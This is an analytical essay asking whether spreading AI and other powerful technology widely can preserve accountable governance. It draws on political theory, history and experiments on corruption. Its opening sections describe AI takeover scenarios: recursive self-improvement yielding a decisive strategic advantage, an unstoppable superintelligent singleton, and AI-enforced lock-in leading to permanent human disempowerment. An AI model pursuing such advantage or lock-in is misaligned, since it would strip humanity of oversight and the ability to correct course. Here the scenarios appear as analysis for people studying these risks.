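# Can spreading powerful technology widely preserve governance when people are corruptible?

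## What the question asks and the terms it needs

One old proposal for preventing tyranny is to spread powerful technology so widely that no person or group can rule the rest. George Orwell made a version of it about weapons in 1945, and the software developer Vitalik Buterin has called for spreading defensive technology in the age of artificial intelligence (AI). The proposal is in doubt because people abuse power, and because people who own the same tools can still differ greatly in what they can make others do.

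Suppose a company gives every adult on Earth the same AI assistant. The assistant can write software, run a business, argue a legal case and plan a political campaign, all better than a good human professional. Nearly everybody uses it to earn a living or avoid paperwork, but one person wants to rule. What stops that person?

Billions of other people also have the assistant, and they can use it to spot the fraud, patch the computers, warn each other and organise. This defence could fail in several ways. The company may have kept a switch that turns the assistants off. The would-be ruler may be rich enough to run ten thousand copies day and night while most people run one. People may each wait for somebody else to act first. The would-be ruler may not need to win if they have a weapon frightening enough to make the others give in. Or next year's much better assistant may reach that one person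 a few months before it reaches anybody else.

### Access, control and power

*Wide distribution* means that most people, or very many independent groups, can use a powerful technology for their own ends. Mobile phones are widely distributed in this sense, but nuclear weapons are not, even though several countries own them.

*Access* is being able to use a technology. *Control* is being able to inspect it, change it and keep it running without anyone's permission. Someone who rents an AI assistant through a company's website has access, but loses it if the company closes the account. Someone who downloads an open-weight model (an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) has much more control, but still depends on other people to sell them chips and electricity. In the example, the company gave everyone access but may have kept control, in which case its chief executive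 could be the person to worry about.

Power is harder to define, and theorists have never agreed on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces one long dispute. Max Weber and Robert Dahl define power as something one person exercises over another. In Dahl's version, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Thomas Hobbes and Hannah Arendt define it as a capacity to act, alone or together. Some later writers, among them Amy Allen and Steven Lukes, treat power over others as a special case of the capacity to act, since a person may be able to impose their will. Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg think the word has two meanings and that theorists should stop trying to merge them.

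The question of distribution doesn't require settling that dispute, but it does require both ideas. *Power to* is the ability to get things done. *Power over* is the ability to make others comply, or to harm them with impunity. A tractor gives a farmer power to plough, while a landlord who can evict the farmer has power over the farmer. If every farmer in the valley gets a tractor, they all plough more, but the landlord can still evict any of them. So a technology can increase everyone's power to without changing anyone's power over others. Because harm counts as power over only when it can be done with impunity, two neighbours with rifles don't have power over each other in this sense as long as each would suffer consequences for shooting the other.

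The philosopher Iris Marion Young, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, objected to treating power as something people can have more or less of. She saw it as a relation between people. On that view, it is much less clear what it would mean to hand out power over others than to hand out assistants.

### Corruptible people and common rules

*Corruptibility* is the tendency of people to misuse power for themselves or their group. The definition includes misuse for a group because an official can rob one half of a country to benefit the other half without keeping any of the money. People come to misuse power in several ways. Holding power can change them, as when an honest police officer begins to take bribes after ten years of nobody questioning him. Power can also attract people already inclined to abuse it, such as a school bully who joins the police for the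 badge. Or the situation can reward abuse, as when an officer who would rather be honest works in a station where those who refuse bribes end up on night shifts. These causes need different remedies. A limit on years of service might help with the first but would do little about the second.

*Governance* is the making and enforcing of common rules in a way that can hold rulers to account and correct mistakes. A town has it if the council can set a speed limit, the police can fine the mayor for breaking it, and voters can get it repealed if it proves to be a mistake. Governance requires more than the absence of a tyrant, so a country of a thousand fortified villages does not have it if no village can conquer another but no shared law binds them.

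### One power at the top, or many

A technology is *offence-dominant* when attacking with it is cheaper or easier than defending against it. A rough test is how much a defender has to spend to cancel out one dollar of the attacker's spending. If the answer is ten dollars, offence has the advantage. If it is ten cents, defence has it, as the trenches and machine guns of the First World War often did: soldiers who had dug in were very hard to push out. (Whether it pays to strike first is a separate matter, though the two often go together. Two sides that both think it does will have trouble trusting each other even if neither wants a war.)

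A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to defeat all opposition combined. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* requires that the lead be enough for complete world domination, with two qualifications. The advantage is relative to its time, so a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because a ruler may have to be safe from future attackers as well as present ones. Someone with an engineered plague could kill a large part of humanity without gaining control over the survivors. With AI, the usual worry is that a modest lead could grow into a decisive one through recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then does the same. The end point would be superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans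 in nearly every field.

An actor who had such an advantage and used it could create a *singleton*. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could stop. Bostrom also included a moral code that tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people follow the code and can recognise who else does, it becomes worthwhile for everybody else to join, which makes the code self-enforcing.

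That last case suggests that wide distribution and a singleton may be compatible. If billions of people with equal assistants all enforced the same rules against domination, and those rules guided enough of what they did, their world might count as a singleton even though nobody ruled it. It is still useful to distinguish the two, because most of the singletons people fear have somebody in charge.

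A *multipolar world* has several or many independent powers, like today's world of rival states. The term covers only the relations between the powers, so three dictators with three robot armies would make a multipolar world even though nearly everyone in it would be helpless.

*Lock-in* is a state in which some values, rulers or institutions become fixed for a very long time and can no longer be corrected. The essay *what is lock in* collects several definitions, which differ in scope. Lukas Finnveden counts any property of the world as locked in if it will very probably stay true for a very long time, which would include a permanent end to slavery. Jess Riedel starts from a singleton run by artificial general intelligence whose values are stable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives examples of how lock-in might happen. Every regime depends on supporters, and it could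 be much easier to make AI supporters permanently loyal than human ones, who waver. A world government's constitution could also last for an extremely long time if AI upheld it and no rival state competed against it.

The narrower definition depends on whether anyone can still put things right. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a similar test for what they call permanent human disempowerment. Humanity must lose both its meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic means of getting it back. It could still be alive and prosperous. People who hand their decisions to machines but can still replace the machines do not meet this test.

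### Three meanings of "democratising"

People who want to spread AI often say that they want to democratise it, and they can mean quite different things.

They may mean that many people can use it. AI researchers seem to usually mean this, when they mean something definite. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined papers on language processing and machine learning that explicitly discussed democratisation. Of these, 59% did not state how it would happen and 75% did not state what it was for. When the papers did give a goal, it was mostly wider access and use, especially for people without expertise.

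They may mean that the public decides what the technology does. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) argue that effectively democratising AI requires governing it democratically, especially for decisions that affect a whole society. Their examples of first steps are Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which the companies brought members of the public into decisions about how their AI systems should behave.

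Or they may mean that a democratic government owns it. France's nuclear arsenal is democratic in this sense. French voters choose the president who commands it, but individual citizens don't possess warheads or vote on where to aim them.

*Democratising AI* (2023) offers another division, separating the democratisation of AI's use, development, profits and governance, and notes that these goals sometimes conflict. For example, once a developer has published a model's parameters, anyone can use and adapt the model, so a later public vote to withdraw it would have little effect. Sharing the profits does not necessarily spread the technology, because a citizen who gets a monthly cheque from an AI company may still have no AI tool to use.

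The proposal to prevent tyranny by spreading technology depends on the first meaning, that many people can use it, and in its stronger forms also on many people controlling it. Control by public vote or a government ministry still leaves one system that somebody runs, so a would-be ruler who captured the company, the vote count or the ministry would control all of it. Wide use has the opposite weakness, because everyone can have an assistant without any procedure for making collective decisions.

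### The argument in five premises

The case for wide distribution, put as an argument, runs like this:

1. When ordinary people hold powerful means of their own, oppressing them is costly.
2. Equal access to a technology gives people roughly equal usable power.
3. When corruptible people abuse their power, other people check the abuse.
4. No single holder of the technology can do irreparable harm alone.
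5. The spread of the technology lasts.

Therefore governance survives, even though people are corruptible.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true (a made-up figure) and the chances were independent, the chance that all five are true would be about 33% ($0.8^5$). The chances are surely not independent, since a technology that favours defence would make several premises more likely at once, so the combined chance could be much higher. Even if a premise is false, courts, elections and treaties might preserve governance without help from widespread technology.

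Premise 1 concerns the ruler's costs. In the example, a government that wants to seize everybody's savings faces millions of people whose assistants hide the money and leak the orders. "Costly" does not mean "impossible", though, and a ruler who can use machines instead of soldiers may accept the costs. "The argument that widespread weapons and tools protect the governed" tests the premise against theory and history, and "How corruptible rulers have been restrained, and what automation changes" tests whether the costs still deter a ruler who needs fewer people.

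The important words in premise 2 are "roughly" and "usable". A billionaire and a bus driver with the same assistant have equal access to it, but the billionaire can do more with it by running it in a data centre. How much inequality is compatible with the argument depends on how large a lead someone needs to win. "Why the same technology does not give everyone the same capability" covers that question.

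Premise 3 can hold even if people are selfish, provided that they have reasons to stop each other and manage to act on them. "Whether power corrupts, and whom it attracts" examines how much abuse there would be to check. The section on restraining rulers is also relevant because it covers the checks that have worked. "Why equally armed people can still be dominated" covers the case where a million people all want the ruler gone, but each waits for someone else to act.

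People usually check an abuse by responding to it, which requires survivors with something left to repair. The argument therefore needs premise 4, which "When one corrupt person can harm everyone" tests. Premise 4 is in tension with premise 1, because giving each person more powerful technology gives an oppressor more to fear from the public but may also give the public more to fear from any one of its members. The argument works best for technologies that are much better at protecting their owners than at hurting other people.

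Premise 5 extends the claim from one moment to the long run. If the spread has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it has only about a 37% chance of lasting a century ($0.99^{100}$). "Proposals for keeping powerful technology evenly spread" examines whether anybody could do better. The premise also raises a puzzle, because a spread of power that lasts indefinitely would itself be locked in by Finnveden's broad definition. Whether it would be locked in under the narrower definition depends on whether the people living under it could still change their rules and correct their mistakes. "Whether a world of dispersed power stays open to change" discusses that question.

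The five premises don't establish the conclusion on their own. All five could be true of the thousand fortified villages, where conquest takes great resources, the villages are evenly matched, each keeps the others in check, none can ruin the rest, and the arrangement endures. The villages would still have no common rules. To reach governance, the argument must also assume that people whom nobody can dominate will make shared rules and keep them. The section "What the arguments and evidence support" judges the argument with that assumption included.

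## The argument that widespread weapons and tools protect the governed

The best-known argument for premise 1, that oppressing people is harder when they have powerful weapons or tools of their own, is in George Orwell's column *You and the Atom Bomb*, which the London weekly *Tribune* published in October 1945, ten weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima. Orwell complained that the newspapers kept printing diagrams of protons and neutrons while hardly anybody asked how difficult the bomb was to make. He thought that question mattered a great deal, because the price of weapons had a lot to do with who ruled whom.

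### Cheap weapons and expensive ones

Orwell proposed that despotism tends to prevail when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that the common people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. He expected exceptions, and he added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". A rifle that makes a village dangerous to cavalry may be nearly useless once the government has aircraft, even though the rifle is still cheap.

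His main evidence was the musket and the rifle. The flintlock musket was fairly efficient and simple enough to make almost anywhere, and he gave it much of the credit for the American and French revolutions. The breech-loading rifle was more complex, but scores of countries could still produce it. It let Boers, Bulgars, Abyssinians and Moroccans fight for their independence, sometimes successfully. He thought every later military invention had favoured the state over the individual.

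These examples mix freedom from foreign rule with having a say in one's own government. Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, beat an invading Italian army at Adwa in 1896 with large numbers of imported rifles, but the rifles gave its people no say in how their emperor ruled.

The decades after 1945 also fit the rule poorly. Orwell expected the few states with atomic bombs to agree tacitly never to use them on each other and to threaten only people who could not retaliate, which would leave subject peoples and oppressed classes more hopeless than ever. The first half was a good forecast. But most European colonies became independent within about thirty years, and many dictatorships gave way to elected governments between the 1970s and the 1990s, even though the dominant weapons were the most expensive ever built. Algerian rebels did fight with cheap weapons, as the rule would suggest, but Polish trade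 unionists in the 1980s had almost no weapons.

He also considered the opposite possibility. If the bomb had turned out to be as cheap and easy to make as a bicycle or an alarm clock, it might have plunged the world back into barbarism, or it might have ended national sovereignty and the centralised police state. He did not say which he thought likelier. ("When one corrupt person can harm everyone" deals with the barbarism.)

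### Being dangerous and being useful

The online writer cousin_it made a modern version of the argument in a reply to the LessWrong forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* The post predicted that advanced AI would make ultra-destructive weapons cheap, with no apparent way to defend against all of them, and concluded that some central authority would have to keep them from everybody else. Most people might do fine under such a monopoly, it suggested, because AI could produce so much that a few mildly generous rulers could keep everyone comfortable at little cost to themselves.

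cousin_it answered that people also have an urge to lord it over others, and that in many of them it is much stronger than the urge to be kind. The masses had always been economically valuable to the powerful, and it had done them little good, since someone can mine diamonds and still be a slave. On this account the gun changed their position. Once a peasant could learn to shoot a knight dead, rulers had to take peasants seriously, and democracy followed. cousin_it called this "threat-value" and concluded that cheap offence-dominant weapons are a good thing. They would let a handful of people harm the strongest powers, though in cousin_it's view never defeat them.

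The two also drew opposite lessons from North Korea. The post's author considered its nuclear weapons a useful deterrent because they let a weak state stop the United States from imposing its will, and inferred that a few generous people with terrible weapons could protect everyone else from ruthless rivals. cousin_it pointed out that the bomb protects the regime, while North Korean citizens have no comparable weapon to use against it. That seems right, and it limits what anyone can infer from the spread of a weapon between governments, since one more state owning nuclear weapons may leave the people who live there less protected.

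The story about guns is too simple as history. China had gunpowder by the ninth century but remained a monarchy until 1912. Rebels were strong enough to remove an emperor in 1368, but they replaced him with another, the peasant who founded the Ming dynasty. Guns don't explain present differences between countries well either. Americans own far more guns per person than Canadians or Danes do, but their democracy is not obviously more secure.

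The broader claim that rulers concede rights when they are frightened has better support. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, found that European governments between 1820 and 1938 tended to extend the vote when neighbouring countries were in revolt. They measured the threat of revolution by events in neighbouring countries because these could alarm a government whatever its own voting laws were. Those governments presumably feared privately owned guns no more than they feared crowds, barricades and soldiers who might refuse to fire.

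Being dangerous and being useful are also harder to separate than the diamond mine example implies. A miner who can strike threatens the owner because the owner needs the diamonds. England, Castile, France and Portugal all had well-established parliaments in the late Middle Ages, and a monarch who needed money for a war had a reason to call one. Subjects who could withhold taxes could bargain even if they were unarmed. By the end of the seventeenth century, however, only the English parliament was sovereign. The section "How corruptible rulers have been restrained, and what automation changes" further discusses how rulers depend on other people's cooperation.

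### Bands in which any man can kill any other

Hunter-gatherer bands come closer to meeting the rule's conditions than any modern country does. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, men hunt large game with bows and poisoned arrows. The anthropologist James Woodburn noted that the same weapons let any man kill another from ambush or while the victim sleeps, at little risk to himself. Christopher Boehm (1999), in *Hierarchy in the Forest*, made this part of a general theory. He argued that nomadic foragers also have the wish to dominate, but the weak combine to dominate the strong. They start with gossip and ridicule, move on to disobeying or shunning the offender, and may walk off and leave him. Very occasionally they kill him, which weapons make practical because a small man with a spear is dangerous to a large one.

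Boehm's most vivid case comes from Richard Lee's fieldwork among the !Kung of the Kalahari. A man named /Twi had killed three people. The community ambushed him in full daylight, and as he lay dying all the men shot poisoned arrows into him until, an informant said, "he looked like a porcupine". Then the women and men stabbed the body with spears. This spread the responsibility, so a vengeful relative had no single person to pursue.

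It is hard to know how typical this was. Boehm estimated that he had covered perhaps half of the available ethnography in English and French, favouring the better accounts, and found a few dozen usable reports of people punishing would-be bosses. He found executions on three continents but said he had too few cases for statistics. He knew of no nomadic band in which a bully had ruled for life. The closest case was a physically powerful shaman in Greenland who had killed repeatedly and whose neighbours were still treating him with great respect when the observers left.

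Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Fiercely Egalitarian*, studied fewer societies more systematically. They coded 666 paragraphs from 73 ethnographic documents on the Hadza, Mbuti, San and Okiek for customs that keep people equal, and dropped 123 that mentioned none. A second coder checked a tenth of the material and agreed 81.4% of the time. Poisoned arrows were an important check among the Hadza, where people were wary of openly breaking norms although bloodshed was rare. The Mbuti and San relied more on mockery, public criticism and, in extreme cases, exile. In all three groups, people moved often and could leave a domineering neighbour.

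The Okiek also hunted, but they had fewer of these levelling customs. Their lineages held rights to honey and other products of the land, sons inherited beehives and livestock, and moving away was harder. This suggests weapons alone did not produce the equality, though Thomson and colleagues warn that they chose groups already famous for equality, and that ethnographers are more likely to record a levelling custom than its absence. Boehm's examples also suggest that weapons were not enough. The Kwakiutl of the American Northwest Coast and the Calusa of Florida were foragers who became hierarchical after they settled. Yet the Tolowa and Coastal Yurok, neighbours of the Kwakiutl who also settled and stored food, kept their leaders weak.

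Poverty isn't a sufficient explanation either. Hawkes observes in *Hunting and the Evolution of Egalitarian Societies* that the great apes accumulate no wealth yet have male dominance hierarchies. One possible explanation separates two kinds of equality, as *The Evolution of Equality* (2024) does. The weak kind, in which there is no real political hierarchy, may exist because everyone has access to the means of coercion. The strong kind, with compulsory sharing and elaborate gift networks, seems to have come from the need to survive bad luck in hunting.

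None of this required unusually good people. *Egalitarianism among hunter-gatherers* (2026) describes an experiment in which Stibbard-Hawkes, Smith and colleagues asked 117 Hadza adults to divide food between themselves and an unspecified campmate. Participants decided in private, away from camp, and could take food as well as give it. According to Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026), only 40.9% of those who started with more shared any, and 30% claimed extra. Of those who started with less, 58.8% took from the other person, often more than they needed for an even split. The most common choice was to take everything. Outcomes were fairly equal only when the person choosing had started with less. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to govern corruptible people, because it means rough equality can come from people pressing their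 own claims. The experiment is only indirect evidence about weapons, because participants couldn't threaten each other.

Leaders in these bands also lacked the bodyguards and loyal police that every modern ruler has. Boehm, Barclay and colleagues (1993) mention in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* that a community can readily assassinate an overbearing leader who lacks them. Leaders had no defense against poisoned arrows partly because they had no guards. Even in these bands, the protection that weapons gave the governed did not extend into the household, where Boehm describes men exercising authority over children and often over wives.

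### Rulers who chose who would be armed

Bands had no ruler to decide who owned a bow. Medieval kings had some say in who owned weapons, which makes the effect of those weapons harder to infer from the historical record. Allen and Leeson (2015), in *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption*, asked why only England made the longbow a mainstay of its army, although it was the best missile weapon in Europe for over a century. France and Scotland kept using the crossbow despite repeated defeats by the longbow.

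*Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption* argues that the longbow was dangerous to kings. It was cheap and easy to make, and a ruler who adopted it had to train large numbers of subjects to use it, so a noble who wanted the throne could easily find trained archers. Only England's rulers were secure enough to accept that risk. Other rulers chose a weapon that was less effective against foreigners because it made them safer at home. An earlier version of the paper tests this by comparing political stability, reliance on missile weapons and relative wealth across countries and over time.

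The weak point in Allen and Leeson's argument is England's supposed stability. When Bruce Schneier (2016) posted the abstract of their paper on his security blog, in *Security Trade-offs in the Longbow vs. Crossbow Decision*, a reader listed the Barons' Wars, the revolt against Edward II, the rising of 1381, Henry IV's coup and the Wars of the Roses. Other readers offered more practical explanations for the choice of weapon, such as that crossbows suited the defence of castles and took days rather than years to learn. The argument requires only that England was more stable than its rivals, and late medieval France, whose borders moved back and forth for centuries, was not very stable. Still, the list of revolts makes it hard to be confident that the kings of England felt safe.

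Even if the theory is right, widespread weapons protected the governed less than Orwell's phrase "democratic weapons" suggests. The rebels kings feared were nobles who commanded archers. When commoners did rebel in 1381, they entered London, killed the Archbishop of Canterbury and got Richard II to promise an end to serfdom. Within weeks, Richard withdrew the promise and began executing the leaders.

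The theory also means that armed subjects and mild government could go together even if weapons restrain nobody. If only secure rulers dare to arm the public, armed populations will tend to live under secure rulers, who may have less reason to be brutal. Rulers could also rely on outsiders instead of arming the public. *The golden age of mercenaries* (Leeson and Piano, 2021) describes how Italian city-states replaced citizen armies with hired foreigners between the mid-thirteenth and mid-fifteenth centuries, despite already knowing the mercenaries' terrible reputation. Whatever their reasons, the change took military force out of the citizens' hands.

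### Conscripts and voters

Later governments had less choice. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage assembled figures on the armed forces of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They found that armies grew enormously once railways could move and supply them, and saw little sign that the French Revolution was the turning point. In the late twentieth century, precise long-range weapons made mass armies less desirable again.

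The vote spread during the railway age, as it should have if arming millions of men gave them political weight. Britain conscripted men from 1916 and gave nearly all adult men the vote in 1918, along with many women. But industry, literacy and trade unions were spreading in the same decades, so the timing is weak evidence for the theory. Prussia fits the theory poorly. It introduced general conscription in 1814, yet from 1849 until 1918 it weighted votes for its lower house by the taxes people paid. Germany as a whole let all men vote for its national parliament from 1871, but the emperor still chose the chancellor and commanded the army.

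The state owns a conscript's rifle and gives him his orders. Conscripts threaten the ruler mainly when whole units change sides, as the Petrograd garrison did in 1917 when it joined the crowds and brought down the tsar. The Bolsheviks seized power later that year and established a new dictatorship.

Private gun ownership doesn't guarantee protection from a government. Guns were common in Iraqi homes under Saddam Hussein, whose government handed out many of them to tribes and party loyalists. In March 1991, after Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, rebels took control in 14 of the country's 18 provinces within weeks. The regime still had the Republican Guard, tanks and helicopter gunships, and it crushed the revolt, killing tens of thousands of people.

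The United States, Britain and France then sent troops to northern Iraq to set up a safe area for Kurdish refugees, and barred Iraqi aircraft from the region. Iraqi forces withdrew from much of it later in the year, and the Kurds governed themselves there from then on. The southern rebels also had rifles, but they had no such help while they were fighting and were defeated. This contrast fits Orwell's proviso better than his rule, although it doesn't isolate the effect of removing aircraft, because foreign protection included more than that.

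### Phones, crowds and cameras

Communication tools help people organise rather than fight. With a phone, people can find out that others are angry too and where they plan to meet. Orwell was sceptical of hopes for such tools. He wrote that people had once expected radio to bring nations together, but it had become a way of insulating them from each other.

In *Liberation Technology* (2020), Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei tested the hopeful view in Africa. They matched maps of mobile phone coverage from 1998 to 2012 with the locations of protests and with surveys of who took part. Phone companies might build masts where protest was already likely, so Manacorda and Tesei also used lightning, which damages equipment and slows the spread of coverage for reasons unrelated to politics. Phones increased protest, but only during economic downturns. They seem to have made people respond more strongly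 to bad times and to their neighbours' decisions to join in, rather than creating new grievances.

Phones were just as available to people who wanted to organise violence. *Technology and Collective Action* (Pierskalla and Hollenbach, 2013) found that phone coverage made organised violence more likely across Africa. But *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (Shapiro and Weidmann, 2015) found less insurgent violence where coverage expanded in Iraq after the 2003 invasion, probably partly because residents could inform on insurgents more safely and the authorities could listen in. So phones may help rebels or the government, depending on whom residents want to help and who can monitor the network.

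Movements that get people into the street also often fail. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, the political scientist Erica Chenoweth (2020) counted campaigns since 1900 that tried to overthrow a government or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 65% of the time in the 1990s, but less than 34% of the time after 2010, when smartphones and social media were spreading to most of the world. Armed campaigns did even worse after 2010, succeeding about 8% of the time, which counts against the view that the weak need weapons.

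Chenoweth attributed much of the decline to the movements themselves. Average peak participation in a campaign fell from about 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010, and newer movements relied heavily on street demonstrations and less on strikes and patient organising. Phones may have contributed to this by making it easy to gather a crowd before building an organisation. Governments had also learned from earlier revolutions how to respond.

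Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied one of those responses, facial recognition in China. Using records of local government purchases and data on unrest, they found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI after episodes of unrest. To test whether it worked, they used the weather, since people protest more on pleasant days. Good weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology, so in this case AI helped rulers contain protest. The companies that won the contracts then developed more new software, including for commercial customers, so the purchases also helped to improve the technology.

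### Cheap drones in Myanmar

The war in Myanmar has tested the rule with a newer weapon, the commercial drone. After the army seized power in February 2021 and shot demonstrators, many young people joined armed resistance groups. They could not buy fighter jets, so they adapted commercial drones to drop small bombs. In October 2023 an alliance of three ethnic armies began an offensive in the north-east, using large numbers of drones against army posts, and took one town after another. By August 2024 it had captured Lashio and the army's regional headquarters there. For a while, cheap drones seemed to have given the army's opponents the advantage.

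The army then bought its own drones, many of them Chinese, along with jamming equipment that cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. It also dropped bombs from motorised paragliders, which were cheap too. During 2025 it recovered several of the towns it had lost. It held elections in December 2025 and January 2026 in the areas it controlled, and the party it backed won. Resistance forces still held large parts of the country, including most of Rakhine State in the west.

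Jamming was only part of the army's recovery. The army had begun conscription in 2024, and its aircraft kept bombing towns that the rebels had taken. China restricted exports of drones and parts and put pressure on the northern armies, one of which handed Lashio back in April 2025. The rebels' lead in small drones lasted only a year or two, but these other factors make it hard to say how much the army's new drones and jammers achieved by themselves.

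### What mattered besides the price

Drones and poisoned arrows are both cheap, but extra drones give their owner a much greater advantage than extra arrows do. A Hadza man with fifty arrows is hardly safer than one with five, because either can be killed in his sleep, whereas an army with ten thousand drones has a large advantage over a village with ten. A cheap weapon therefore protects people best when a few are enough and a ruler can't make himself safe by stockpiling more. Guards make even arrows less effective against a ruler, which may be why arrows protected people so much better in a camp of thirty than they would in a capital city.

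Supply also matters. A reader of Schneier's blog noted that a man could make a longbow with a hand axe, a knife and a small fire, whereas a crossbow took more equipment, which made it easier for nobles to control who had one. Orwell valued the breech-loading rifle partly because it was easy to smuggle and used little ammunition. Phone users and Myanmar's rebels had access to their tools without fully controlling them, because phones depend on masts that a government can switch off, and the rebels depended on foreign factories and a neighbour's export rules.

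The cases also differ in how many people have to act together. One Hadza archer can remove a bully, but in Iraq even capturing 14 provinces was not enough. When success takes thousands of people, the most important tool may be the one they use to organise, and rulers can monitor or cut off that tool more easily than they can collect every rifle. Equally armed people are also vulnerable to each other. The philosophical paper *Domination without Inequality?* calls this "mutual domination" and points out that people in this position may still feel strong pressure to ingratiate themselves.

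The evidence supports Premise 1 only in a limited form. People with effective weapons and tools of their own have repeatedly made it harder for rulers to compel obedience, and sometimes too hard. The evidence that such weapons and tools produce accountable government is much weaker. Armed Ethiopians kept their emperor, and Ming rebels crowned a new one. The foragers who did keep their leaders weak also relied on mockery, shared norms and the ability to leave.

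## Whether power corrupts, and whom it attracts

When a !Kung hunter kills a large animal, his companions complain that it is thin and hardly worth carrying home. One of them explained the custom to Richard Lee by saying that a young man who kills a lot of meat comes to think of himself as a chief and of everyone else as his servants, and that someday his pride will make him kill somebody.

On this theory, power changes people. The theory may not explain /Twi, the killer his neighbours ambushed, because he may have been violent all along. Other killers may strike because they expect a rival to strike first, not because they are proud or violent by nature.

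People who say that power corrupts often conflate three causes of abuse: power's effect on its holder, its appeal to bad people, and situations that reward abuse. Once everyone has powerful technology, the amount of abuse to check under premise 3 depends on which causes are at work.

Observers can't easily tell whether power corrupts people or attracts those who are already corrupt. If a ministry is full of thieves, the work may have corrupted them, they may have joined in order to steal, or almost anybody in those jobs might steal. Researchers can begin to separate these explanations by assigning power at random, or by measuring people's honesty before they gain power.

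### Handing out power at random

In 1887 the historian Lord Acton wrote to Mandell Creighton, whose history of the popes he thought too forgiving, that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely." He added that great men are almost always bad men, which could just as easily mean that bad men are more likely to become great as that power corrupts them.

David Kipnis ran an early experiment on whether power corrupts in 1972. He had business students manage workers in a simulated company, without telling them that the workers did not exist. Some managers could raise wages, dock pay and fire people, while others could only use persuasion. The managers with extra powers tried to influence the workers more often, thought less of their work and wanted to keep more distance from them. They also tended to credit the workers' output to their own control rather than the workers'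 motivation. Psychologists often cite the experiment as evidence that power makes people feel entitled. *Interpersonal Power* (2013) does so, but adds that the consequences of power are not always bad. The managers' view of motivation may have been reasonable, since it is harder to tell whether a worker is diligent or scared when you can fire them.

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues recruited 478 business students at a Swiss university and picked 162 of them at random as leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how to divide real money with followers who sat in the same room and had no say. With one follower, the default gave the leader 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 extra points and leave the follower with 60 fewer.

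Some leaders had three followers instead of one. Some had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points and reduced their followers' total by 180. Leaders with one follower and three options had an estimated 39% chance of making a greedy choice. The chance was about 60% for leaders with either the extra followers or the extra option, and 78% for those with both.

These are large effects, but they don't show that power changed anyone's character. Bendahan and colleagues kept the total loss the same when they added followers, so each of three followers lost only 20 points where a single follower would have lost 60. The fourth option tripled the prize. Leaders may have been greedier because they could gain more or because the harm was spread more thinly. (Real power often has both features. An official who steals one cent from each of a million people makes $10,000 and hardly hurts anybody.)

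The second experiment followed 168 leaders over fifteen rounds. Beforehand, only about 3% of participants said a responsible leader should choose the greedy option, and everyone then learned this result. All leaders began with one follower and three options. After five rounds, 72 of them got two more followers, and after another five, those 72 also got the very greedy option.

Among leaders who had not endorsed greed beforehand, 47% of those whose power stayed low never made a greedy choice in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those who gained power. For leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of being greedy in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% to 39% as their power increased, while it stayed at about 14% for the others. Most of the increase came when the bigger prize appeared, which again suggests temptation more than a change of character.

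Leaders who scored high on a personality test of honesty started out less greedy, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of added power. The effect was strongest in leaders with high testosterone, though so few leaders gained power that this result is worth replicating in a larger sample. *Does Power Corrupt the Mind?* (2019), a later experiment, varied the same two kinds of power and came closer to measuring a change in the leader. Leaders with more followers reasoned about moral problems in a less principled way, while more discretion over payouts enabled leaders to act selfishly.

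### When power makes people kinder

DeCelles and colleagues expected the effect of power to depend on moral identity, meaning how central being a moral person is to someone's view of themselves. *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012) reports a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. In both, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, but people with a strong one acted less selfishly. The students in the experiment could each take up to ten points from a shared pool. Those who had just written about an ordinary day took about 6.5, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about a time when they had power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one about 5.5.

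Lamprinakos and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that power can increase or decrease cheating, depending on which thoughts it makes people more confident in.

This seems to conflict with the Swiss result that honesty was no protection. The results may differ because remembering a powerful moment is different from holding power over somebody's money. Bendahan and colleagues made this criticism of much of the earlier research. The leaders in their experiment earned $59 on average, which gave them more reason to be greedy.

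Reviews that pool many studies give a more reliable average than a single study. Zhang and Wei (2023) combined 132 samples and found that power, meaning control over things other people need, goes with more unethical behaviour, while status, meaning other people's respect, goes with less. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) pooled 813 samples with 269,534 participants and found that powerful people pay more attention to rewards, feel better and behave with less restraint. Less restraint can be harmful or helpful, since it might lead someone to steal or to interrupt a bully.

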